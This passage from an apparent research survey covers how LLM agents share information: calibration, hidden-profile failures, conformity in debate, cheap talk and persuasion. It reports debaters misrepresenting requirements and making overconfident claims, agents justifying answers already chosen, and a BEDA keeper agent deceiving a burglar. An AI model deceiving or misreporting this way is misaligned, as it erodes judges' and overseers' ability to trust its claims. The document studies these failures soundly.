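The average can also be too low. A model may put all its probability on responses that give Paris as the answer, but split it between those that begin with "Paris" and those that begin with "The answer is". This lowers the probability of the first token without making the answer less likely to be right.

Training can widen the gap. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research in which training a model to imitate text tended to leave its confidence calibrated, while training it with rewards made it overconfident. An alternative to using token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence. In models trained on human feedback, stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities, though it also tends to be too high (Chu and Shen, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, 2026). The recent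 measurements below are of stated confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about CONCAT's number.

### How well do models know when they are right?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern, which arises when accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

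Agents in a team mostly agree on easy questions, where messages change nothing, and disagree on hard ones, where their confidence is most inflated. Averaging calibration over all questions therefore makes their confidence look more trustworthy than it is on the hard questions, where a receiver needs it.

A much harder test produced a much larger error. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of settling each one. They excluded 13 that already had solutions or were badly posed. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 0.617, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Part of this error comes from the design, because a model that picks problems that look solvable to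 it will pick many it is too optimistic about. The model was also predicting its future success, which differs from judging an answer it has already given.

The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems for which it had forecast at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70.

To compare answers from a single model, it is enough that the model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a team of different models, a given confidence must also correspond to the same probability of being right for every model. On the task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether an answer was right in five of six frontier models, but average confidence differed widely and consistently between models. On such a task, a rule that follows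 the most confident agent would mostly follow whichever model usually reports higher confidence.

### What overconfidence costs the receiver

Suppose a source states a confidence of 0.9 on a set of two-option questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. A receiver that is right 75% of the time compares 0.9 with its own 0.75 and switches to the source's answer whenever they disagree. It expects to gain 15 percentage points of accuracy but loses 15, falling from 75% to 60%. If the two agents' errors are independent, the receiver corrects a wrong answer on 15% of questions and abandons a right one on 30%.

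The receiver could detect the source's overconfidence without learning the right answers. If the source were right 90% of the time, the two agents would disagree on 30% of questions, but they disagree on 45%. Setting the probability of disagreement, c + q − 2cq, to 0.45 with the receiver's accuracy c = 0.75 gives q = 0.6, the source's true accuracy. This check requires the receiver to know its own accuracy and the agents' errors to be independent. If they share errors, they agree more often, which makes an overconfident source seem more accurate than it is.

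Underconfidence is also harmful. If a source is right 90% of the time but states a confidence of only 70%, the same receiver ignores it and misses a gain of 15 points.

### Does the message contain what the receiver needs?

A perfectly calibrated probability can omit information that another agent needs. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, whichever type it knows. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they would know whether the connectors match if they told each other the types.

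Chu and Shen separate three requirements. Sufficiency means that the format of the message can carry the necessary information. Selection means that the sender picks the relevant evidence, and utilization means that the receiver draws the right conclusion from it. To measure sufficiency, they use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The "reporting loss" is then

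lowest expected log loss given the agents' exact probabilities − lowest expected log loss given all their evidence.

For the connectors this is log 2 − 0, or 0.693 with natural logarithms, which is as bad as guessing. Chu and Shen generated all their test cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction for each case and compare the models' predictions with it.

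In the monitoring task, probability reports are sufficient. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. The machine has an even prior chance of being faulty. Suppose that the inspection is right 75% of the time, and that it and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent's odds of a fault are then 3 × 7/3 = 7, a probability of 0.875. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² corrects for that and gives odds of 38.1, a probability of 0.974. In general, for n agents,

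joint log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone.

With this correction, reports from two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, reproduced the ideal prediction for all 32 patterns of readings. Averaging their probabilities gave a loss of 0.514, compared with 0.440 for the corrected rule.

The compatibility task extends the connector example with capacity and temperature requirements. In the lookup task, one agent holds a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry the team needs. These are the numbers of right answers for Qwen3.5-27B when messages could total at most 64 tokens:

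| Method | Compatibility (of 60) | Lookup (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled probabilities | 44 | 52 |
| Facts sent by a fixed rule | 60 | 74 |
| Facts chosen by each agent separately | 60 | 69 |
| Facts chosen in turn | 53 | 100 |
| Question first, then reply | not applicable | 100 |

The model's probabilities in the compatibility task were exact, so the 16 errors came from the format. In another task, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss from 0 to 0.693. The measured penalty from having Qwen3.5-27B send probabilities was always within 0.02 of the calculated loss.

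The sender's choice of entries explains the lookup results. A sender that doesn't know the question can fit only a few entries into its message. The fixed rule sent seven entries and included the needed one in 29 of 100 cases, while the model sent 4.9 on average and included it in 19. Asking first solves the problem, much like the declaration of ignorance that Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee recommended. But it took three model calls instead of one, and about 12,200 tokens of computation instead of 4,700, even though the messages were shorter. The cost k should therefore include the computation behind a message as well as its length.

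Asking first was also unnecessary once a program compressed the table, because the whole table then fit within the limit. The model answered all 50 sampled questions correctly. A complete compressed table with 1,024 entries fit into 256 tokens, so the model had all the information it needed, but it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

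Taking turns did worse than choosing separately in the compatibility task because of the instructions. The first speaker had three relevant facts and enough allowance to send them all, but the instructions limited it to two. A necessary fact was missing in all seven errors.

### Sending beliefs instead of actions

CONCAT passes on an answer without the source's confidence in it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows what this omission can lose, even if the receiver reasons perfectly. In a case that uses the numbers from the paper's mathematical model, Alice and Bob must choose action 0 or 1. Alice's first clue gives action 1 a probability of 0.70, and Bob's clue moves this to either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice also has a second clue, but its meaning depends on Bob's.

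If Bob reports 0.55, Alice can work out what his clue was. Half the time, her second clue then lowers the probability to 0.45, so they should choose action 0. If they exchange only preferred actions, Bob recommends action 1 whether his belief is 0.85 or 0.55, so Alice learns nothing from this and they make the worse choice a quarter of the time.

Bias can remove this advantage. Shi and colleagues consider reports that exaggerate or understate the speaker's own belief, or lean towards what the other agent has just said:

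report = 0.5 + a × (own belief − 0.5) + b × (other's last report − 0.5).

An honest report has a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, Bob reports 0.725 when his belief is 0.55. If Alice assumes he meant the nearer of the two values she expects, she reads it as 0.85 and misinterprets her own second clue. She may then arrive at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.45. Because the distortion is consistent, a correction learned from past cases can recover the honest figure, provided it uses both Bob's report and Alice's.

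Shi and colleagues tested this on mazes where two agents each see half the cells. Small networks trained for the task improved from round to round when they exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged actions. Adding bias made their performance collapse, and the correction restored nearly all of it.

Pretrained language models benefited less. With GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, stating probabilities worked no better than stating actions, and with GPT-4.1-mini only slightly better. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, but success remained low, and the test used only 30 mazes. Part of the gain was also unrelated to sharing uncertainty. The right move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right did about as well as the learned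 correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than this rule.

Passing on full responses did not help either. Success was close to zero for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the task, describes one way such conversations fail. One agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mistake was not apparent at first.

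This helps reconcile the maze results with those of Chu and Shen, where sharing facts worked better than sharing probabilities. In their tests, a program copied each fact into a fixed format that left little room for misreading. Agents that describe a maze in their own words have to agree on a format first.

Turning knowledge into instructions also lowers team performance when nobody has private information. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had models build block structures that started partly complete. A single builder that saw every view of the target reached 92% to 93% completion. The team reached 40% to 46% when three more agents gave the builder instructions and everyone saw every view. The comparison overstates the loss from communication, because the lone builder also had a tool that suggested correct moves.

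### Why agents leave out what only they know

In most teams of language models, the agents choose what to say. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) used HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions based on a classic design from social psychology, to test how well this works. In each decision, all the agents share some facts that favor a wrong option, and each agent also has facts of its own. The combined facts point to the right option.

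In one task, four agents choose an evacuation site. The right choice is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as walking trails. But all four agents know that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes North Hill look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that together suggest that the tunnel to East Town is blocked.

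Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups after discussion and 73.3% when a single agent had every fact.

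Language-model agents can combine facts once they have them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew at the start of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without this rule, agents leave out facts that only they have. In PACE, every agent disclosed all its private evidence in only 6% of cases.

Tambe's rule for helicopter pilots, which takes into account the chance that teammates lack a fact, suggests one reason. HiddenBench agents are not told that their facts differ, and an agent that assumes everyone has the same information in effect sets that chance to zero. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three tasks only to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

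A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the evidence and votes. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini's gain may be exaggerated, since it scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without any procedure.

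Asking some agents simply to disagree is riskier. On the three tasks, telling one of the four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The problem was worse in larger groups. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is rough, because each group size was tested on different tasks, and most sizes on only five. Still, it counts against enlarging a team to bring in more information, which is a common reason for doing so.

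### How agents respond to what they read

Zhu and colleagues measured conformity by inventing participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, instead let three copies of a model debate with one another. For comparison, they ran a "reflection" condition in which the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. This separates the effect of messages from the effect of extra thinking. These are the main results:

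| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of answer settled before the agent writes any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy of debate minus initial vote, points | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection, points | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The first two rows come from making agents answer right after reading the messages, before they wrote any reasoning. In debate, an agent had often already switched to the answer it went on to defend, so the reasoning it then wrote seems to have justified a decision it had already made. Agents can still respond to the arguments they read. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning in a message had about twice as much influence as the bare answer.

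Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, found a compatible result when they deleted parts of agents' messages in five kinds of team. Performance fell significantly when they removed the reasoning or the checks of earlier work. Ensuring that messages included such content corrected up to 86.2% of failed cases.

A Bayesian receiver should give more weight to a reliable source, and the agents in Batra and colleagues' tests did so. The researchers measured influence by the log-odds of the other agent's answer against the receiver's own. Describing the other agent as having a strong track record instead of a poor one raised this by 0.56 for Qwen, 0.88 for Llama and 1.91 for Gemma. A Bayesian receiver that learns a source is right 80% of the time instead of 50% should raise it by log 4, or 1.39. The descriptions gave no percentages, so we cannot tell whether the models reacted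 too little or too much. Calling the other agent a professor had less effect than describing its track record in every model.

The agents also departed from Bayesian updating by giving more weight to messages labelled as their own. When another agent's message was labelled as the receiver's own earlier response, with the wording unchanged, the log-odds of the answer it supported rose by 0.75 to 1.30. Who wrote an argument can be relevant if one author is more reliable, but these agents were copies of the same model.

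The small gains in accuracy do not show how often agents abandon right answers, because a net gain is the share of answers corrected minus the share made wrong. A team that gains 1 point might change 5% of its answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, or 15% and 14%. This matters for deciding which messages to send, because a rule that blocked only the harmful ones would gain the first team another 4 points and the second another 14.

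Debate also made agreement much less informative. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of reflecting groups. By the formula for effective votes, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting agents as 1.70 to 2.10. In an earlier three-round test, groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity chose the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A coordinator that treats the final agreement of three debating agents as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

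### Do agents reason about one another?

To judge what a message is worth, a speaker has to predict what the receiver will do. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied such predictions in pairs of agents that could not communicate. Each agent had a fixed depth, or order, of reasoning. An order-0 agent does not model its partner's reasoning. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts what the partner will do and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

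Pairs coordinated well only when their orders differed by one. In a repeated game, both agents scored 5 points in a round if they chose different options and nothing if they chose the same one. Pairs whose orders differed by one always earned the maximum of 75 points, while other pairs averaged between 0 and 22. In a simulated kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs whose orders differed by one finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, and the others took 84 to 100.

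Deeper reasoning therefore doesn't help by itself. Mu and colleagues give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road, try to avoid each other, and collide because they swerve to the same side. When one agent reasons exactly one order deeper than its partner, it predicts the partner correctly, which is enough to coordinate the pair. Mu and colleagues also built an agent that tracks which order best predicts its partner's moves and adapts to it.

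In this game, a message such as "I'll take A" would gain a badly matched pair up to 5 points a round if the partner believed it. It would gain nothing for a pair that already coordinates. So the value of a message depends on how well the agents can already predict each other, which neither agent's confidence in its own answer would show.

Prompting agents to consider one another can change their behavior without improving the result. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. When each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, the groups developed stable, complementary roles, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of groups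 without the instruction.

### Which failures shrink in better models?

As models get larger, mistakes in using a message seem to shrink the most. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, Qwen3.5-27B always passed on the question when it spoke first. The 9-billion-parameter version occasionally left it out, and the smaller Gemma model did so in 32 of 50 exchanges. When Gemma's final reader received both the question and the right table entry, it always answered correctly.

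Calibration also improves with size and reasoning, but less reliably. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. On average, reasoning models were 53.5% confident and succeeded 54.2% of the time, while other models were 66.5% confident and succeeded 52.8% of the time.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models using the Brier score, here applied only to the confidence stated in the chosen answer. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was newer than many of the others but had the worst, 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from knowing more answers.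 But a perfectly calibrated model would score no worse than 0.25 on average, so Flash-Lite's result does show poor calibration.

The forecasts about open conjectures show that even a very capable model can be overconfident when the problems are hard enough. As models improve, their overconfidence may mainly shift to harder questions.

Working with a partner remains difficult even for strong models. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, both alone and paired with an identical copy. Nearly all did worse in pairs than alone, even when the single model had to combine the same two half-maps. Larger models and those that reason at length generally did better, while the performance of small models distilled from larger ones dropped the most when paired. Having a strong model handle the first few turns of the conversation before a weak one took over closed much of the gap.

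Ability less reliably predicts whether agents disclose what only they know. On HiddenBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.1% when the facts were divided among agents, the highest of the 15 models. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in that condition than when agents had all the facts, and the GPT-5 models did not clearly beat the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Li and colleagues found that neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted how well a group did. These models date from 2025, so today's strongest models may share more.

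The loss from an unsuitable message format, however, cannot shrink. If two agents truthfully report a 50% chance that the connectors match, no receiver can tell from those reports whether they do.

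## Should an agent share when interests conflict?

The calculations so far have assumed that the agents want the same outcome. If they don't, a message has one value for the receiver and another for the sender. With a₀ and a₁ again standing for the receiver's actions without and with the message,

value to the receiver = expected U_R(a₁) − expected U_R(a₀),

value to the sender = expected U_S(a₁) − expected U_S(a₀) − k,

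where U_R and U_S are the two agents' utilities and k is the cost of sending. The helpful observer at the window used the student's utility as her own, so she had only one value to consider.

Now suppose the observer is hungry too. The student thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the Mexican truck is behind the building, so he settles for Korean food, worth 6 to him. The observer can see that the truck is there, with one meal left. If she tells him, he will walk over and get it, for a utility of 10 − 2 = 8. She had planned to buy that meal herself, also for a utility of 8, and would otherwise eat Korean food, worth 7 to her. Telling him the truth would therefore raise his utility by 2 and lower hers by 1.

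Telling him would increase their combined utility, but she will keep quiet unless she gives his lunch at least half as much weight as her own. If he could pay her for the information, any payment worth between 1 and 2 would leave both better off.

### Claims that the receiver cannot check

Suppose instead that the student thinks there is a 0.8 chance the truck is there, so he is about to go and look. The observer wants him to believe it is absent. But if he knows that she wants the last meal, he knows she would call out "It isn't there!" whether or not that was true, so he learns nothing from her message and ignores it.

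Economists call such messages cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by sending them and has made no binding promise about what it will say, and the receiver cannot check them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one would gain by changing only their own. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. This is an equilibrium because the receiver can't learn anything from uninformative messages, and the sender has nothing to gain from sending accurate information that will be ignored. If the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side loses whatever the other gains, no equilibrium is better than babbling for either side.

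Partly shared interests allow partly informative messages. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number that matters to both sides and a receiver who then chooses an action. They proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, fixed mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

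For example, suppose an engineer knows what share of a budget a repair needs, while the manager considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The manager wants to spend exactly that share, and the engineer wants to spend 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the squared difference between the share spent and the share they want. If the manager believed exact figures, the engineer would add 0.1 to all of them, so exact figures are not credible.

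The engineer can, however, credibly report whether the share is above or below 0.3. The manager then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". If the true share is 0.3, the engineer would like to spend 0.4, which is equally far from the two midpoints. The engineer therefore prefers to say "below" for any lower share and "above" for any higher one, so the report is honest. The report reduces the manager's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the engineer's from 0.093 to 0.041.

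In this example, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of 0.1 allows only two ranges, a bias of 0.02 allows five, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows no informative message.

A sender who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are can still give informative comparisons. A seller who wants a sale regardless of quality cannot credibly praise a single product, but if two products earn the same commission, the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, the buyer's value for each product, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Telling the buyer which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too.

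### Evidence that the sender can only withhold

Some messages can be checked, such as a quotation from a document or a program's output. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, then in equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

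Suppose that used cars are rated from one to five stars, with each rating equally likely, that every seller has a certificate stating the rating, and that buyers pay according to the rating they expect. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect three stars, so sellers with four or five would show their certificates. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have one, two or three stars, or two on average, so sellers with three would show theirs too. Buyers would now expect an average of 1.5 stars from a silent seller, so sellers with two would also show theirs. Only sellers with one star would have nothing to gain by doing so.

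This reasoning fails if the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose that half of the sellers, regardless of quality, have no certificate. In equilibrium, buyers expect a silent seller's car to have 2.57 stars, so sellers whose certificates show one or two stars stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers without certificates.

Receivers in a team of language models face this difficulty and another. The agents in HiddenBench left out facts that would have helped their own team, so a receiver cannot assume that an agent kept quiet because the facts were unfavorable to it.

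### Choosing what to investigate

A sender can also influence a receiver by deciding what to find out. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result in full. The prosecutor gets a utility of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

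Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases, but the prosecutor can do better with a flawed one. The best investigation for him always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. It therefore points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor, but a very slightly more accurate investigation would remove the tie.)

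The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates correctly, but gains nothing from it. She is right about all the guilty defendants and four in seven of the innocent ones, which adds up to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. She would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone. The same prosecutor would get different results under the rules of the earlier models:

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Just verdicts |
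|---|---|---|
| Make claims that the judge cannot check | 0% | 70% |
| Show or withhold proof that the judge knows he has | 30% | 100% |
| Choose the investigation, then report its result | 60% | 70% |

The third result holds only if the prosecutor cannot hide or distort an unfavorable finding. If he could, the judge would have no reason to believe the favorable ones.

The judge in this example knows what the prosecutor wants. In *Attention to Entropic Communication*, Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024) instead model a listener, Bob, who trusts the speaker, Alice, completely, even though their utilities differ. Alice doesn't lie, because Bob would stop believing her if he found out, but she can choose which part of the truth to tell. In their example, she chooses a topic that leads Bob to an action between the best one for him and the best one for her.

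Suppose Bob wants to get as close as possible to a patch of mushrooms, and Alice knows that it is 1 km east of him. She would rather he went to a place 1 km from his starting point, in a direction 60 degrees north of east. Bob has no idea which direction to take, so if she says nothing, he stays where he is. If she tells him everything she knows, he walks to the mushrooms. In both cases he ends up 1 km from the place she prefers.

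Suppose Alice can also report a single distance, along a direction of her choice. She does best to tell Bob truthfully how far the mushrooms lie towards the north-east, which is 0.71 km. He walks that far north-east and ends up 0.37 km from the place she prefers and 0.71 km from the mushrooms. Her message helps him, but less than the whole truth would have.

If Bob knew what Alice wanted, he could work out the true direction from what she told him. Her best direction is always 45 degrees to the left of the true one, so on hearing "north-east" he would walk due east and find the mushrooms. Alice would then have to change her strategy. Selective honesty works on Bob only because he doesn't consider why Alice chose to tell him what she did.

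### When a public forecast makes everyone worse off

Information can also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose one farmer's crop does well in wet years, another's does well in dry years, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer harvests 49 tons in a good year and 1 ton in a bad one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the tons he or she ends up with, so both dislike risk.

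If the farmers agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 25 tons whatever the weather, for a utility of 5. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of a utility of 7 or 1, which averages 4. Suppose a reliable forecast becomes public before they sign. The farmer who will have a good year refuses to sign, so there is no insurance. Each farmer's expected utility, calculated before the forecast, falls from 5 to 4. Each would give up as much as 9 of the 25 tons to delay the forecast until after they had signed.

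A farmer who could hear the forecast in secret would want it. The first farmer would sign if her own harvest was going to be bad and refuse if it was going to be good:

| Who hears the forecast before signing | First farmer's expected utility | Second farmer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| The first farmer, in secret | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

She would therefore pay for a forecast that lowers the farmers' combined utility. Her advantage disappears if the second farmer suspects that she knows. He would then infer from her willingness to sign that she expects a bad harvest, so he would refuse, and both would be back at 4.

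None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes a lone decision-maker whose options are the same with or without the information. Here the public forecast removes an option, because a contract needs both farmers to sign and the other farmer won't sign once the forecast is public.

A forecast that destroys the farmers' insurance might still be worth having if they could use it to improve their planting and grow more. In this example, harvests would have to increase by more than 56% to make up for the lost insurance.

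### Does competition between debaters inform a judge?

In adversarial debate, two senders with opposite interests argue before one receiver, the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their human judges. A debater shares whatever helps it win, so the judge gains only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

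Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the debater with the right one is more persuasive with probability w. If this is independent of whether the judge alone would be right, the debate works like a source with q = w. An ideal judge who is right 70% of the time alone therefore gains only if w exceeds 0.7. If w were 0.6, a judge who always sided with the more persuasive debater would drop from 70% accuracy to 60%.

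Competition between debaters tends to bring out evidence that the judge can check. If both debaters have the same documents, any passage that bears on the answer helps one of them, who will quote it. Claims that the judge cannot check are more of a problem. Wolitzky's lecture describes one way to get the truth from two senders: take an action that both dislike whenever their reports differ. A judge with two possible verdicts cannot do this, because each verdict is what one of the debaters wants.

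Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyze when debate gives a judge new information. Let Y be the right answer, X what the judge already has and M the debaters' messages. An ideal judge can gain only if

I(Y; M | X) > 0,

where I is the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much M reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X.

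Chen and colleagues treat competitive debate as cheap talk. Because babbling is always one of its equilibria, the worst equilibrium leaves an ideal judge only as accurate as it was before the debate. Competition alone can therefore improve the judge's accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. They cite two groups that found settings in which competitive debate did inform the judge. One of these groups also found that models tend to be more persuasive when they defend the right answer.

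They also prove that debaters who seek consensus do at least as well as competitive ones, and that collaborative debaters do at least as well as either. This ranking is less informative than it sounds because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two. Debaters who seek only consensus also have a useless equilibrium, in which both give the same fixed answer whatever the question. Collaborative debaters do well because the model defines their utility as the amount of information in their messages. Prompting a language model to be informative doesn't necessarily give it that aim.

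The experiments are therefore more important than the ranking. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers on three kinds of task, with the first model in each pair also acting as the judge. They scored the results by F2, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, and gives more weight to finding errors. These are the averages over ten runs, out of 100:

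| Pair (judge first) | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored lower than the stronger model alone for all four pairs of models. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. An independent rater found that their transcripts contained the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence. Collaborative debate scored two to three points higher than the stronger model alone for three of the four pairs.

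F2 exaggerates the harm from competition, because it rewards agents that flag errors readily. If 60% of the answers contained errors, an agent that flagged every answer would score 88. A separate run was also scored with F1, which weights precision and recall equally. When GPT-4o-mini judged a debate with Llama, competitive debate scored 60 and collaborative debate 76. When Llama was the judge, the scores were 73 and 76, so most of the gap in the first case seems to depend on which model was judging.

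The collaborative debaters also had advantages unrelated to their aims. They debated only when their initial answers differed, while the competitive debaters debated every question. Letting the competitive debaters skip questions on which they initially agreed improved their results, but they still did worse than the collaborative debaters. The collaborative debaters were also asked to support their claims with quotations, which were checked word for word. Part of the improvement may therefore come from replacing cheap talk with evidence that the debaters could not misreport.

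### Language models that choose what to tell

A language-model agent that talks to several others, some with different interests, has to decide which facts to share with whom. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this decision. For each possible fact, a small trained model estimates the probability that it is true and the probability that the other agent knows it. The system then applies a rule to these estimates to select facts, and a language model puts them into words.

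Both "adversarial" and "alignment" acts require the speaker to be nearly certain that a fact is true. For an adversarial act, the speaker must also be nearly certain that the listener does not know the fact, and for an alignment act, that the listener does. These names are misleading because whether a message is helpful or hostile depends on its effect on the listener's utility, which the definitions leave out. Helpful speakers also tell people true things they don't know, so the observer who warned the student that the truck was absent would count as adversarial. Telling people what they already know, as in an alignment act, usually has no value.

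One test was a game in which a keeper tries to trick a burglar into opening the wrong container. In a published example, the burglar is looking for a watch in a resin container. The keeper points out that the resin container is making noises and that someone opened it ten hours ago, calls it suspicious, and recommends a plastic one, which the burglar chooses.

BEDA raised the keeper's success rate from 52.7% to 73.3% with GPT-4.1-nano, and from 80.2% to 92.7% with Qwen2.5-14B. With random estimates of what the burglar knew, the success rates were only 59.3% and 80.9%, so accurate estimates accounted for most of the improvement. But the burglar's poor reasoning also contributed. The burglar in the example knows that the keeper wants to mislead him, and with two containers he could limit the keeper's success rate to 50% by ignoring the keeper and tossing a coin.

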